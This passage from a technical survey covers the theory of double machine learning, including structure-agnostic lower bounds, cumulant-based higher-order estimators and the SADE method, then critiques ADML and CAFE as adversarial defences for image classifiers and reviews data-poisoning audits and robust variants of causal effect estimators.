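The theory predicts a gain of this kind. With s relevant features out of p, the lasso's error is of order √(s·log p/n). First-order orthogonality requires this error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so s must be much smaller than √n/log p. Second-order orthogonality relaxes the rate to n^(−1/6), so s need only be much smaller than n^(2/3)/log p. For the simulation these bounds equal about 10 and 42, yet the second-order method worked with 100 relevant features. The bounds omit constants and describe only how the limit grows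 with the sample, so an analyst can't use them to determine how many features are too many.

In simulations with 2,000 observations and 5,000 features, Mackey and colleagues estimated that the method breaks down at around 100 relevant features. With 5,000 observations and 2,000 features, the estimate was around 550, and with 10,000 observations and 1,000 features, the method still did very well with 800 relevant features. Each result comes from a single simulated problem with linear nuisance functions, independent Gaussian features and this one discount distribution.

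### What any method can do with black-box estimates

The Gaussian barrier above applies to orthogonal equations, so a quite different method might still do better. *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) sets up a framework for studying how small any method can make its worst-case error. The analyst has fresh data and fitted nuisance models, and assumes only that the true functions lie within some unknown distance of the fitted ones. This setting is called structure-agnostic because the analyst assumes nothing about smoothness or about how many features matter.

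One of their targets is the average covariance between treatment and outcome among people with the same features. This is the quantity in the numerator of the residual regression. They prove that the worst-case error of any method is at least of the order of

(error in the treatment model) × (error in the outcome model) + n^(−1/2)

and that the standard first-order estimator achieves this rate. Results of this kind rest on pairs of situations that the data can't tell apart.

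Suppose the fitted models give every customer a 50% chance of being offered a discount and a 50% chance of buying. In the first situation, the models are right and the two events are independent, so the covariance is zero.

In the second case, the features divide customers into ten billion tiny groups. In a random half of the groups both probabilities are 60%, and in the other half both are 40%. In every group, 25% of customers both get the discount and buy. The covariance is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11 in the first half and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 in the second, so the average is −0.01.

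In both situations, a single customer from an unknown group has a 25% chance of each of the four combinations of discount and purchase. Only two customers from the same group could reveal a difference, and a sample of 10,000 would almost never contain such a pair. No method can therefore distinguish a covariance of 0 from one of −0.01. The difference of 0.01 is the product of the two models' errors, 0.1 × 0.1.

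In 2024, Jin and Syrgkanis extended the result to the average effect of a yes-or-no treatment. According to *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), they also covered the average effect on the people who received it. Neither of these earlier works assumed a partially linear model. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) adds that assumption and shows that double machine learning still has the best possible rate for yes-or-no treatments.

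That last result holds even though the noise in a yes-or-no treatment is far from Gaussian, because the distribution of the noise depends on the features. If a customer has a 90% chance of a discount, the noise η is 0.1 or −0.9, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. At 50% the variance is 0.25. Any error in the treatment model therefore carries over into the estimated moments, and the product of that error and the outcome model's error brings back the second-order term that the new equation was meant to remove.

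### The Gaussian case for every method

Jin and colleagues also settle the question that the work on orthogonal equations left open. Suppose η is Gaussian, independent of the features, and has a variance σ² that the analyst knows exactly. Even then, the worst-case error of any method is at least of the order of the product of the two nuisance errors, apart from a factor that depends on logarithms. This factor is constant if the error in the price model shrinks like a power of n, and for n^(−1/4) it is (1/4)³ = 1/64. No method can therefore achieve a better rate, but the theorem doesn't rule out one that is better by a constant factor. Even a guarantee that the nuisance errors are small for every customer, and not just on average, wouldn't improve the rate.

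A comparison of covariances gives the intuition. The covariance between the price residual and the sales residual is

θσ² + E[Δq·Δg]

Suppose the noise and the model errors are all Gaussian, and the errors vary so irregularly with the features that they look like noise. The two residuals are then jointly Gaussian, so their variances and covariance describe them completely. When σ² = 1, an effect of 3 with unrelated model errors and an effect of 2.99 with errors whose average product is 0.01 both give a covariance of 3. A small change in the variance of ε makes the residuals' distribution the same in both situations, so they can't be told apart from the data. The formal proof matches moments to construct situations that are hard to distinguish.

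Knowing σ² does help with one part of the bias. The analyst can divide the average product of the residuals by σ² instead of by the average squared price residual, which errors in the price model inflate. This removes the term −θE[Δg²] from the bias but leaves the product of the two errors. With errors of 0.1 and an effect of 3, the bias changes from −0.02 to +0.01.

### Cumulant-based estimators

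When η isn't Gaussian, its higher cumulants contain the information that the covariance lacks. For a variable with mean zero, the second cumulant κ₂ is the variance, the third is the third moment, and the fourth is the fourth moment minus three times the squared variance. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third onwards. Unlike moments in general, cumulants add when independent variables are summed.

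This makes them easy to estimate from imperfect residuals. The price residual is η minus the error in the price model. If that error is independent of η and has size r, it changes the fourth moment by an amount of order r², but the fourth cumulant only by an amount of order r⁴. For the discount distribution and an error of 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, the fourth moment rises from 8.05 to 8.29, while the fourth cumulant falls only from 5.05 to 5.047.

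Jin and colleagues prove that structure-agnostic methods can't avoid this problem when estimating the moments themselves. Their worst-case error is at least of order r³ for the third moment (which equals the third cumulant) and r² for the others. Estimators that rely on separately estimated moments therefore can't reach arbitrarily high orders.

Their own estimators, called ACE, use cumulants throughout. After fitting the nuisance models on separate data, the procedure splits the remaining observations in two. The first half provides the cumulants of the price residual. The second half provides θ from an equation of the same form as before, the sales residual minus θw, multiplied by a polynomial in the price residual w. For orders 2 and 3, apart from constant factors, the polynomials are

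w² − κ₂ and w³ − 3κ₂w − κ₃

Mackey and colleagues had used these multipliers. Order 1 is ordinary double machine learning. The printed pseudocode computes the moments of Y − ĝ(X), but it should compute those of the price residual T − ĝ(X).

In effect, the order-r estimate is a ratio of cumulants. The numerator is a joint cumulant, which generalises the covariance to r copies of the price residual and one of the sales residual. The denominator is the price residual's own cumulant of order r + 1. The noise contributes θκ_(r+1) to the numerator and κ_(r+1) to the denominator, so their ratio is θ. The nuisance errors contribute only terms of order r + 1, so the bias of the estimate is of the order of

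(ε_g^r·ε_q + |θ|·ε_g^(r+1)) / |κ_(r+1)|

where ε_g and ε_q are the sizes of the errors in the price and sales models. The sampling error is still of order n^(−1/2), but it is also divided by |κ_(r+1)|, and the constants in the bound grow quickly with r.

With a lasso, an order-r estimator allows the number of relevant features to grow almost as fast as n^(r/(r+1))/log p. For r = 3 the exponent is 3/4, while Mackey and colleagues had proved 2/3 for essentially the same equation.

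The guarantee requires the noise η to be independent of the features. Random discounts satisfy this if the company draws them without looking at the customer. If the company gives larger discounts to some kinds of customer, the noise depends on the features and the main theorem no longer applies. Jin and colleagues give a result for the third cumulant when the dependence is slight.

### The cost in variance

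Higher-order equations pay for their smaller bias with a larger variance. If the nuisance functions and cumulants were known and ε had a constant variance, the standard error with multiplier P(η), relative to the standard equation, would be

√(E[η²]·E[P(η)²]) / |E[η·P(η)]|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is never below 1. It can be calculated exactly for the discount distribution:

| Order | Cumulant in the denominator | Relative standard error |
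|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −2.4 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 1.37 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 4.05 |
| 5 | −55.3 | 1.02 |

Efficiency doesn't fall steadily as the order rises. For this distribution, order 4 is very inefficient, but order 5 loses almost no efficiency. The 1.37 for order 3 is close to the ratio of 1.45 that Mackey and colleagues measured.

Jin and colleagues' simulation also fits this pattern. They used the same discounts and 100 features, 40 of which mattered, and repeated the experiment 20,000 times. Order 5 had the smallest bias and total error, and the second-lowest standard deviation after order 1. They left order 4 out of their plots because its error was so much larger. About 95% of the confidence intervals from order 5 contained the true effect.

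A different discount policy would give a different ranking. The odd cumulants of symmetric noise, such as a price that is equally likely to be raised or lowered by the same amount, are zero, which rules out the even orders. An analyst could calculate the table from the residuals, but high moments are hard to estimate because they depend on rare events. In the discount example, the largest discount occurs 5% of the time and accounts for 99% of the sixth moment.

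Suppose the noise η is nearly Gaussian, with 9% of its variance coming from the discounts and 91% from independent Gaussian noise. The total variance is still 1, but the third cumulant shrinks from −2.4 to −0.065 because it scales with the cube of the discounts' size. The relative standard error at order 2 rises from 1.11 to 22. With 10,000 observations and ε of variance 1, the standard error is 0.22 instead of 0.01.

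That would not be worthwhile for nuisance errors of 0.1, where the bias being removed is only 0.02. With the undiluted discounts, by contrast, order 2 reduces the bias to 0.0008 while the standard error rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. A non-zero cumulant is therefore enough for the theorem, but a practical gain requires a cumulant that is large compared with its sampling error. If the estimated cumulant could plausibly be zero, estimating θ involves dividing by something close to zero, and neither the estimate nor its confidence interval can be trusted.

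Raising the order also gains little once the bias is well below the sampling error. Jin and colleagues' theorem limits the order to roughly log n divided by 2·log(1/ε_g). For 10,000 observations and errors of 0.1, the limit is about 2, ignoring constants.

### Escaping the bounds with more structure

The structure-agnostic bounds allow the true functions to differ from the fitted ones in any pattern, including one that changes at random between ten billion groups of customers. A smoothness assumption rules out such patterns. If customers with similar features must have similar probabilities, pairs of similar customers contain information about the models' errors.

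In 2008, Robins and colleagues developed estimators based on higher-order influence functions for causal problems. An influence function describes how the target changes when the population changes slightly. The usual first-order correction averages a function of one observation at a time and leaves a bias that is quadratic in the nuisance errors. A second-order correction estimates that remaining bias from pairs of observations and subtracts it.

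Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a long list of unknown numbers, each measured with noise, where the target is the sum of their squares. Squaring a noisy measurement overestimates the square on average, but multiplying two independent measurements of the same number doesn't, because their errors average out. Their estimator uses such products for the first M numbers on the list and the standard first-order method for the rest. Each product adds variance, so the mean squared error includes a term of order M/n².

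Smoothness means that the numbers far down the list are small, so the analyst knows where to stop. Without smoothness, the largest errors could all lie beyond the first M numbers, and the products would add variance without a guaranteed reduction in bias.

Higher-order methods can require much less smoothness than first-order ones. To estimate the integral of a squared probability density with d variables at the n^(−1/2) rate, the best higher-order methods need the density to have more than d/4 derivatives. The first-order method needs more than d/2, even with the best density estimate, because the error of that estimate must be below n^(−1/4). With eight variables, the thresholds are two and four derivatives. But the higher-order method must be tailored to the assumed smoothness, whereas a first-order correction works with any learner that predicts well. Balakrishnan and colleagues point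 out that their bounds don't rule out a method that matches the first-order estimator in the worst case and beats it when the functions happen to be smooth.

Sparsity offers another way to reduce the error. *Optimally taming biases in black-box models for efficient semiparametric estimation* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the nuisance part of the double-machine-learning error as √(s₁s₂)·log p/n when s₁ features matter for sales and s₂ for price. Methods designed for sparse linear models can replace √(s₁s₂) with the smaller of s₁ and s₂. In the earlier example, with 500 relevant features for sales and two for price, this reduces the factor from about 32 to 2.

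Gu and colleagues also find an improvement that doesn't require smoothness or sparsity. They split a learner's error into approximation error, which is the distance between the truth and the best function the learner could produce, and stochastic error, which comes from having limited data to choose that function. When no available learner can predict the price well, however much data there is, the error of double machine learning is of the same order as the full error of the sales model.

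Their estimator, SADE, doesn't use a price model at all. It gives each observation a weight aᵢ and computes

θ̂ = (1/n)·Σ aᵢ(Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ))

where f̂ is the learned direct effect of the features on sales. The weights must satisfy (1/n)·Σ aᵢTᵢ = 1, so that the price effect comes through at full strength. They must also nearly cancel the difference between any two functions that the learner could have produced. What remains is at most the average squared difference between the two functions, plus a term of the order of the squared stochastic error. The resulting error is of order

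n^(−1/2) + approximation error + (stochastic error)²

For a linear model with 400 terms fitted to 10,000 observations, the stochastic error is about √(400/10,000) = 0.2. The bound for double machine learning includes this error itself, while the new bound includes its square, 0.04. Gu and colleagues prove that no structure-agnostic method can improve on this rate when the price is unpredictable.

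This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, which apply when the analyst has only the fitted functions. SADE also uses the whole set of functions from which the learner chose. A pattern that changes at random between ten billion groups is far too complex to belong to a set that a learner can search effectively with 10,000 observations. It therefore counts as approximation error, which SADE doesn't reduce.

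The result also changes how an analyst should tune the sales model. Analysts usually balance approximation error against stochastic error, which gives the most accurate sales predictions. SADE does better with a more flexible model, whose approximation error is about as small as the square of its stochastic error. If the price is partly predictable, Gu and colleagues have an upper bound but no matching lower bound, so the best possible rate is still unknown.

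## Using double machine learning to defend a classifier

In *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, Lee, Kim and Ro (2023) borrowed the equations of double machine learning to design ADML, a defence for image classifiers. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, ADML raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3 to 9 points, more than most of the additions to adversarial training described earlier. Neyman orthogonality can't explain the gain, though, because the training procedure doesn't preserve orthogonality.

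### The perturbation as a treatment

Lee and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks are much weaker on some classes than on others, and that the same classes stay weak with larger networks and newer training methods. They wanted to measure how much a perturbation harms each prediction, and treated this harm as a causal effect:

| Role | Pricing problem | ADML |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Features of the market | The unattacked image x |
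| Treatment | Price | A perturbation t that makes the network misclassify x |
| Outcome | Sales | The class y |
| Nuisance functions | Models of sales and price | The network f and the PGD attack g |
| Target θ | Effect of price on sales | Effect of the perturbation on the network's output |

Perturbations that fail to change the answer don't count as treatments. The model is

y = f(x) + θt̄ + u

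t = g(x) + v

where t̄ is the list t, t², t³ and so on, and θ contains the matching coefficients of the Taylor expansion of f around x.

To estimate θ, Lee and colleagues start from a formula for the average outcome under a fixed treatment, which averages f(x + t) + (y − f(x + t))/p over the images. Here p is the probability of that perturbation given the image. Differentiating with respect to t, with y and p fixed, gives

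θ̂ = average of −(1/p − 1)·∂f(x + t)/∂t

The estimate is large when the output changes quickly with the perturbation or when p is small. Since p is unknown, the method replaces it with the probability that the attacked network assigns to its wrong answer.

Making θ̂ small directly would take too much computation, because the derivative has 30,720 entries for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 pixel values times ten classes) and training would have to differentiate it again. They use the difference between the attacked and unattacked outputs instead, and then turn the two outputs into cross-entropy losses:

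τ·CE(f(x + t), y) + CE(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1

τ is 1.5 when the attacked network assigns its wrong answer a probability of 40%, but only 0.11 when that probability is 90%. The loss therefore concentrates on images that the attack has only just pushed across a class boundary.

### The training procedure

1. Train the network with ordinary adversarial training. Then lower the learning rate and make ten more passes through the data using the steps below.
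2. Attack every image in the batch with PGD, and split the batch in half.
3. On the first half, compute the loss of an existing defence, such as TRADES.
4. On the second half, keep only the images that the network misclassifies after the attack. Compute τ for each and apply the weighted loss above.
5. Add the two losses and update the network.

The finished network has the same architecture as before and needs no extra computation to classify an image.

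### Reported gains

Lee and colleagues added ADML to standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AWP. They used four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, with the accuracy before and after adding ADML:

| Scheme | Clean | PGD, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
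|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 → 87.5 | 53.4 → 60.7 | 51.2 → 55.8 |
| TRADES | 86.0 → 88.5 | 53.7 → 61.9 | 51.4 → 56.6 |
| MART | 86.4 → 88.3 | 54.3 → 60.9 | 51.5 → 56.2 |
| AWP | 85.9 → 88.2 | 58.9 → 67.4 | 56.8 → 63.1 |

Across all eight networks and four schemes on CIFAR-10, ADML reduced accuracy under AutoAttack in only one case, by 0.4 points. It also helped when the training data included generated images, raising the accuracy of the strongest WideResNet-28-10 trained on such data from 64.0% to 70.5%.

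ADML's figures would be remarkable if they held up. Its 63.1% is five points above the best RobustBench entry trained without extra or generated data (58.09%), though below the best WideResNet-28-10 trained with or without such data (67.73%). The April 2026 leaderboard doesn't list ADML, and no independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared.

Some of the improvement under PGD is only an improvement against a weak attack. In every row of the table, adding ADML widens the gap in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack, from 2.1–2.8 points to 4.3–5.3 points. With a smaller network, VGG-16, and standard adversarial training, the gap grows from 1.8 points to 7.2. Most of that 7.2-point gap appears when PGD uses an adaptive step size, which lowers accuracy from 61.7% to 55.0%.

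The main experiments include no attack designed for ADML. The trained network is ordinary and has no random parts, so AutoAttack should be more reliable here than it was against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. But Zhang and colleagues showed with that defence that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. A reasonable next test would attack ADML with many more steps and restarts, targeting each wrong class in turn.

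The comparison also leaves the source of the gain unclear. ADML networks get ten extra passes of training after the ordinary training, so a fair baseline would get ten more passes with its usual loss. In Lee and colleagues' ablation, removing the batch splitting lowers VGG-16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.4% to 49.4%, and adding the images that survive the attack lowers it to 48.8%. The ablation doesn't set τ to 1, so it can't show whether the weight from the causal formula matters.

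### An instrumental-variable defence

Earlier that year, the same three researchers published a related method in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023). It uses an instrument, a variable that must affect the outcome only through the treatment. Their example is the effect of education on earnings, with how close a person lives to a college as the instrument.

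In CAFE, the defence proposed by Kim and colleagues, the treatment is the feature vector of an attacked image, and the instrument z is the change that the attack made to the features. One small network, h, is trained to turn this change into one that leads to the correct answer, while another, g, is trained to distort the change so that h fails. A penalty keeps g(z) close to z on average. Adding h(z) to the natural features gives what they call causal features.

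A deployed classifier can't use h, because h needs both the attacked image and the original. Kim and colleagues instead look for a small change to the image that reproduces the prediction from the causal features. They then use adversarial training with an added penalty that pulls the classifier's output on the attacked image towards that prediction.

The instrument looks invalid. As evidence that z doesn't affect the outcome directly, Kim and colleagues report that the last part of the network got 0.0% of CIFAR-10 images right when given only z. But if z contained no information about the class, accuracy would be about 10%, the rate for guessing. An accuracy of zero means that z consistently points away from the correct class, because PGD used the label to make it do so.

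CAFE's gains are also smaller than ADML's. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, CAFE added 2.0 to 3.9 points to standard adversarial training and 0.6 to 1.3 points to four stronger schemes. Its best ResNet-18 reached 48.5%. With ordinary adversarial training alone, a ResNet-18 reached 49.5% in the ADML experiments and 43.0% in the CAFE experiments. The two papers used different training settings, including learning rates of 0.5 and 0.1. The 6.5-point gap between these baselines is larger than the 6.1 points ADML adds to the same network, so a fair comparison of the two methods would need matched settings.

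Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later took a different causal approach in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. They estimate whether an image's background helps or misleads the classifier by covering the object with noise and measuring how much confidence in the correct class remains. Training then reduces the influence of misleading backgrounds, and a further loss makes the outputs for object and background orthogonal. They report gains over matched baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but their method doesn't use an orthogonal estimating equation, so it isn't a test of ADML.

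### Average and worst-case insensitivity

Neyman orthogonality is a condition on an average, but an attacker can choose a different change for each input. Suppose a model's output has a slope of +10 for half the inputs and −10 for the other half. Adding 0.1 to every input raises half the outputs by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, so the average doesn't change. An attacker who adds 0.1 to the first half and subtracts 0.1 from the second raises every output by 1.

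The residual equation from the pricing problem has the same weakness. Its slope with respect to an error in the sales model is −η, where η is the part of the price that the features don't explain. Suppose η is +1 or −1 equally often, whatever the features. The effect of an error of size 0.1 in the sales model then averages out to zero if the error's sign depends only on the features. If the error has the opposite sign to η in every record, the equation's average moves by 0.1.

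An overfitted model makes errors of this second kind by accident, and cross-fitting prevents them by using separate data. No way of dividing the training data can stop an attacker who sees the input and causes these errors deliberately after training.

Orthogonality also protects only against small errors, and adversarial perturbations have large effects even though they change the pixels only slightly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the standard WideResNet-28-10 above from 86.7% to 51.2%.

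The same cancellation can occur in ADML's causal parameter, because θ̂ is an average over images and training reduces the magnitude of that average. θ̂ could be zero even for a network that an attacker fools on every image. Two parts of ordinary adversarial training guard against this. The final loss uses cross-entropy, which is never negative, so a loss on one image can't cancel a loss on another. PGD also searches for a harmful change to each image separately.

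### What remains of the statistical guarantee

No part of ADML keeps the guarantee of double machine learning. The original theory serves as motivation for the design:

| Ingredient | In double machine learning | In ADML |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An unknown effect | The response of a known network, which the defender can measure by running it |
| Variation in the treatment | Part of the price varies for reasons unrelated to the features | PGD computes the perturbation from the image, label and network, so only its random start varies |
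| Probability of treatment | Estimated from data | Replaced by the network's confidence in a wrong class |
| Separate data | Nuisance models don't see the records used for the estimate | Both halves of a batch update one network, which has already trained on every image |
| Result | An estimate with a confidence interval | A training loss |

The formula behind θ̂ is not Neyman-orthogonal as printed, because a small error δ in the network's output changes f + (y − f)/p by δ − δ/p = −τδ, which is a first-order effect. The standard formula for a treatment with a few possible values applies the correction (y − f)/p only to observations that received that treatment. These make up a share p of the total, so the average change is δ − p·(δ/p) = 0. The weight τ that ADML uses in training is therefore the coefficient of an error that should have cancelled.

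The Taylor expansion also assumes a smooth function, but ResNets use ReLU, which has a kink at zero. At an input of −1, ReLU and all its derivatives are zero, so the expansion predicts an output of 0 after any change to the input. However, adding 2 to the input gives an output of 1.

The estimated parameter tracks robustness only loosely. Adding ADML to a standard ResNet-18 reduced the size of θ̂ by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by 94% on Tiny-ImageNet, but the gains under AutoAttack were nearly the same, at 6.1 and 5.8 points. ADML is best understood as adversarial training that weights the images differently, and its value depends entirely on how well its accuracy holds up under stronger attacks.

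### When someone corrupts the data

Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, studies whether double machine learning's own estimates withstand an attacker who adds plausible records to the dataset. The study uses the standard orthogonal equation for a yes-or-no treatment, which divides each treated person's prediction error by their probability of treatment. A person who had a 2% chance of treatment, received it and had an outcome 2 below the prediction therefore contributes a term of −2/0.02 = −100 to the average.

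If the dataset has 1,500 records and the estimated effect is 0.5, each such record lowers the estimate by about 0.07, so eight of them make it negative, assuming the analyst doesn't refit the nuisance models. For this case, Kim proves that a simple ranking finds the most damaging set of records, even with nested limits on how many can come from each contributor and site.

Kim's simulations show how much the attacker's choice of records matters after refitting. They used 1,500 records, a true effect of 0.5 and nuisance models of the correct form. Adding 1% more records, chosen to do damage, lowered the estimate by a median of 0.113 when treated and untreated people had similar features, and by 1.761 when the two groups overlapped poorly. Records chosen at random from the same list of plausible ones moved the estimate by less than 0.001 on average.

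Capping the weights limits each record's effect on the estimate. With a cap of 20, each record in the example above contributes −40 instead of −100, and the attacker needs 19 records instead of eight. Kim also proves a bound on how far the estimate can move after refitting, provided the weights are capped and the nuisance models are sufficiently stable. The cap can bias the estimate if the outcome model is wrong, so Kim recommends the highest cap that gives the required protection. In *Robust Orthogonal Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, Huang, Leung and colleagues (2021) modify the estimator to handle the same extreme weights, though not to defend against an attacker.

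Other variants limit the influence of outliers in the outcome. *Penalized Empirical Likelihood for Doubly Robust Causal Inference under Contamination* (2025) combines an outcome model that bounds each record's influence with treatment probabilities chosen to balance the features of the two groups. *SHIFT* (Uehara, 2026) estimates how the outcome changes with a continuous dose. The usual method fits a line to the residuals around each dose by least squares, so one outlier can distort the estimates at all nearby doses. SHIFT uses a loss under which the influence of an extreme residual falls towards zero. At the default setting, a residual ten times the typical scale has about 1/2,000 of the influence of a residual at that scale.

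With a quarter of the records contaminated, SHIFT's largest typical error across five simulated problems was 0.325. Huber's simpler loss, which only caps an outlier's influence, did slightly better at 0.276, but unlike SHIFT it doesn't identify the suspect records. These tests used random outliers, some concentrated at certain doses, rather than records chosen to do the most damage. Uehara warns that extreme outcomes linked to the dose, such as rare but severe reactions to a drug, may be part of the dose's real effect. If they are, a method that discards them will estimate the wrong curve.
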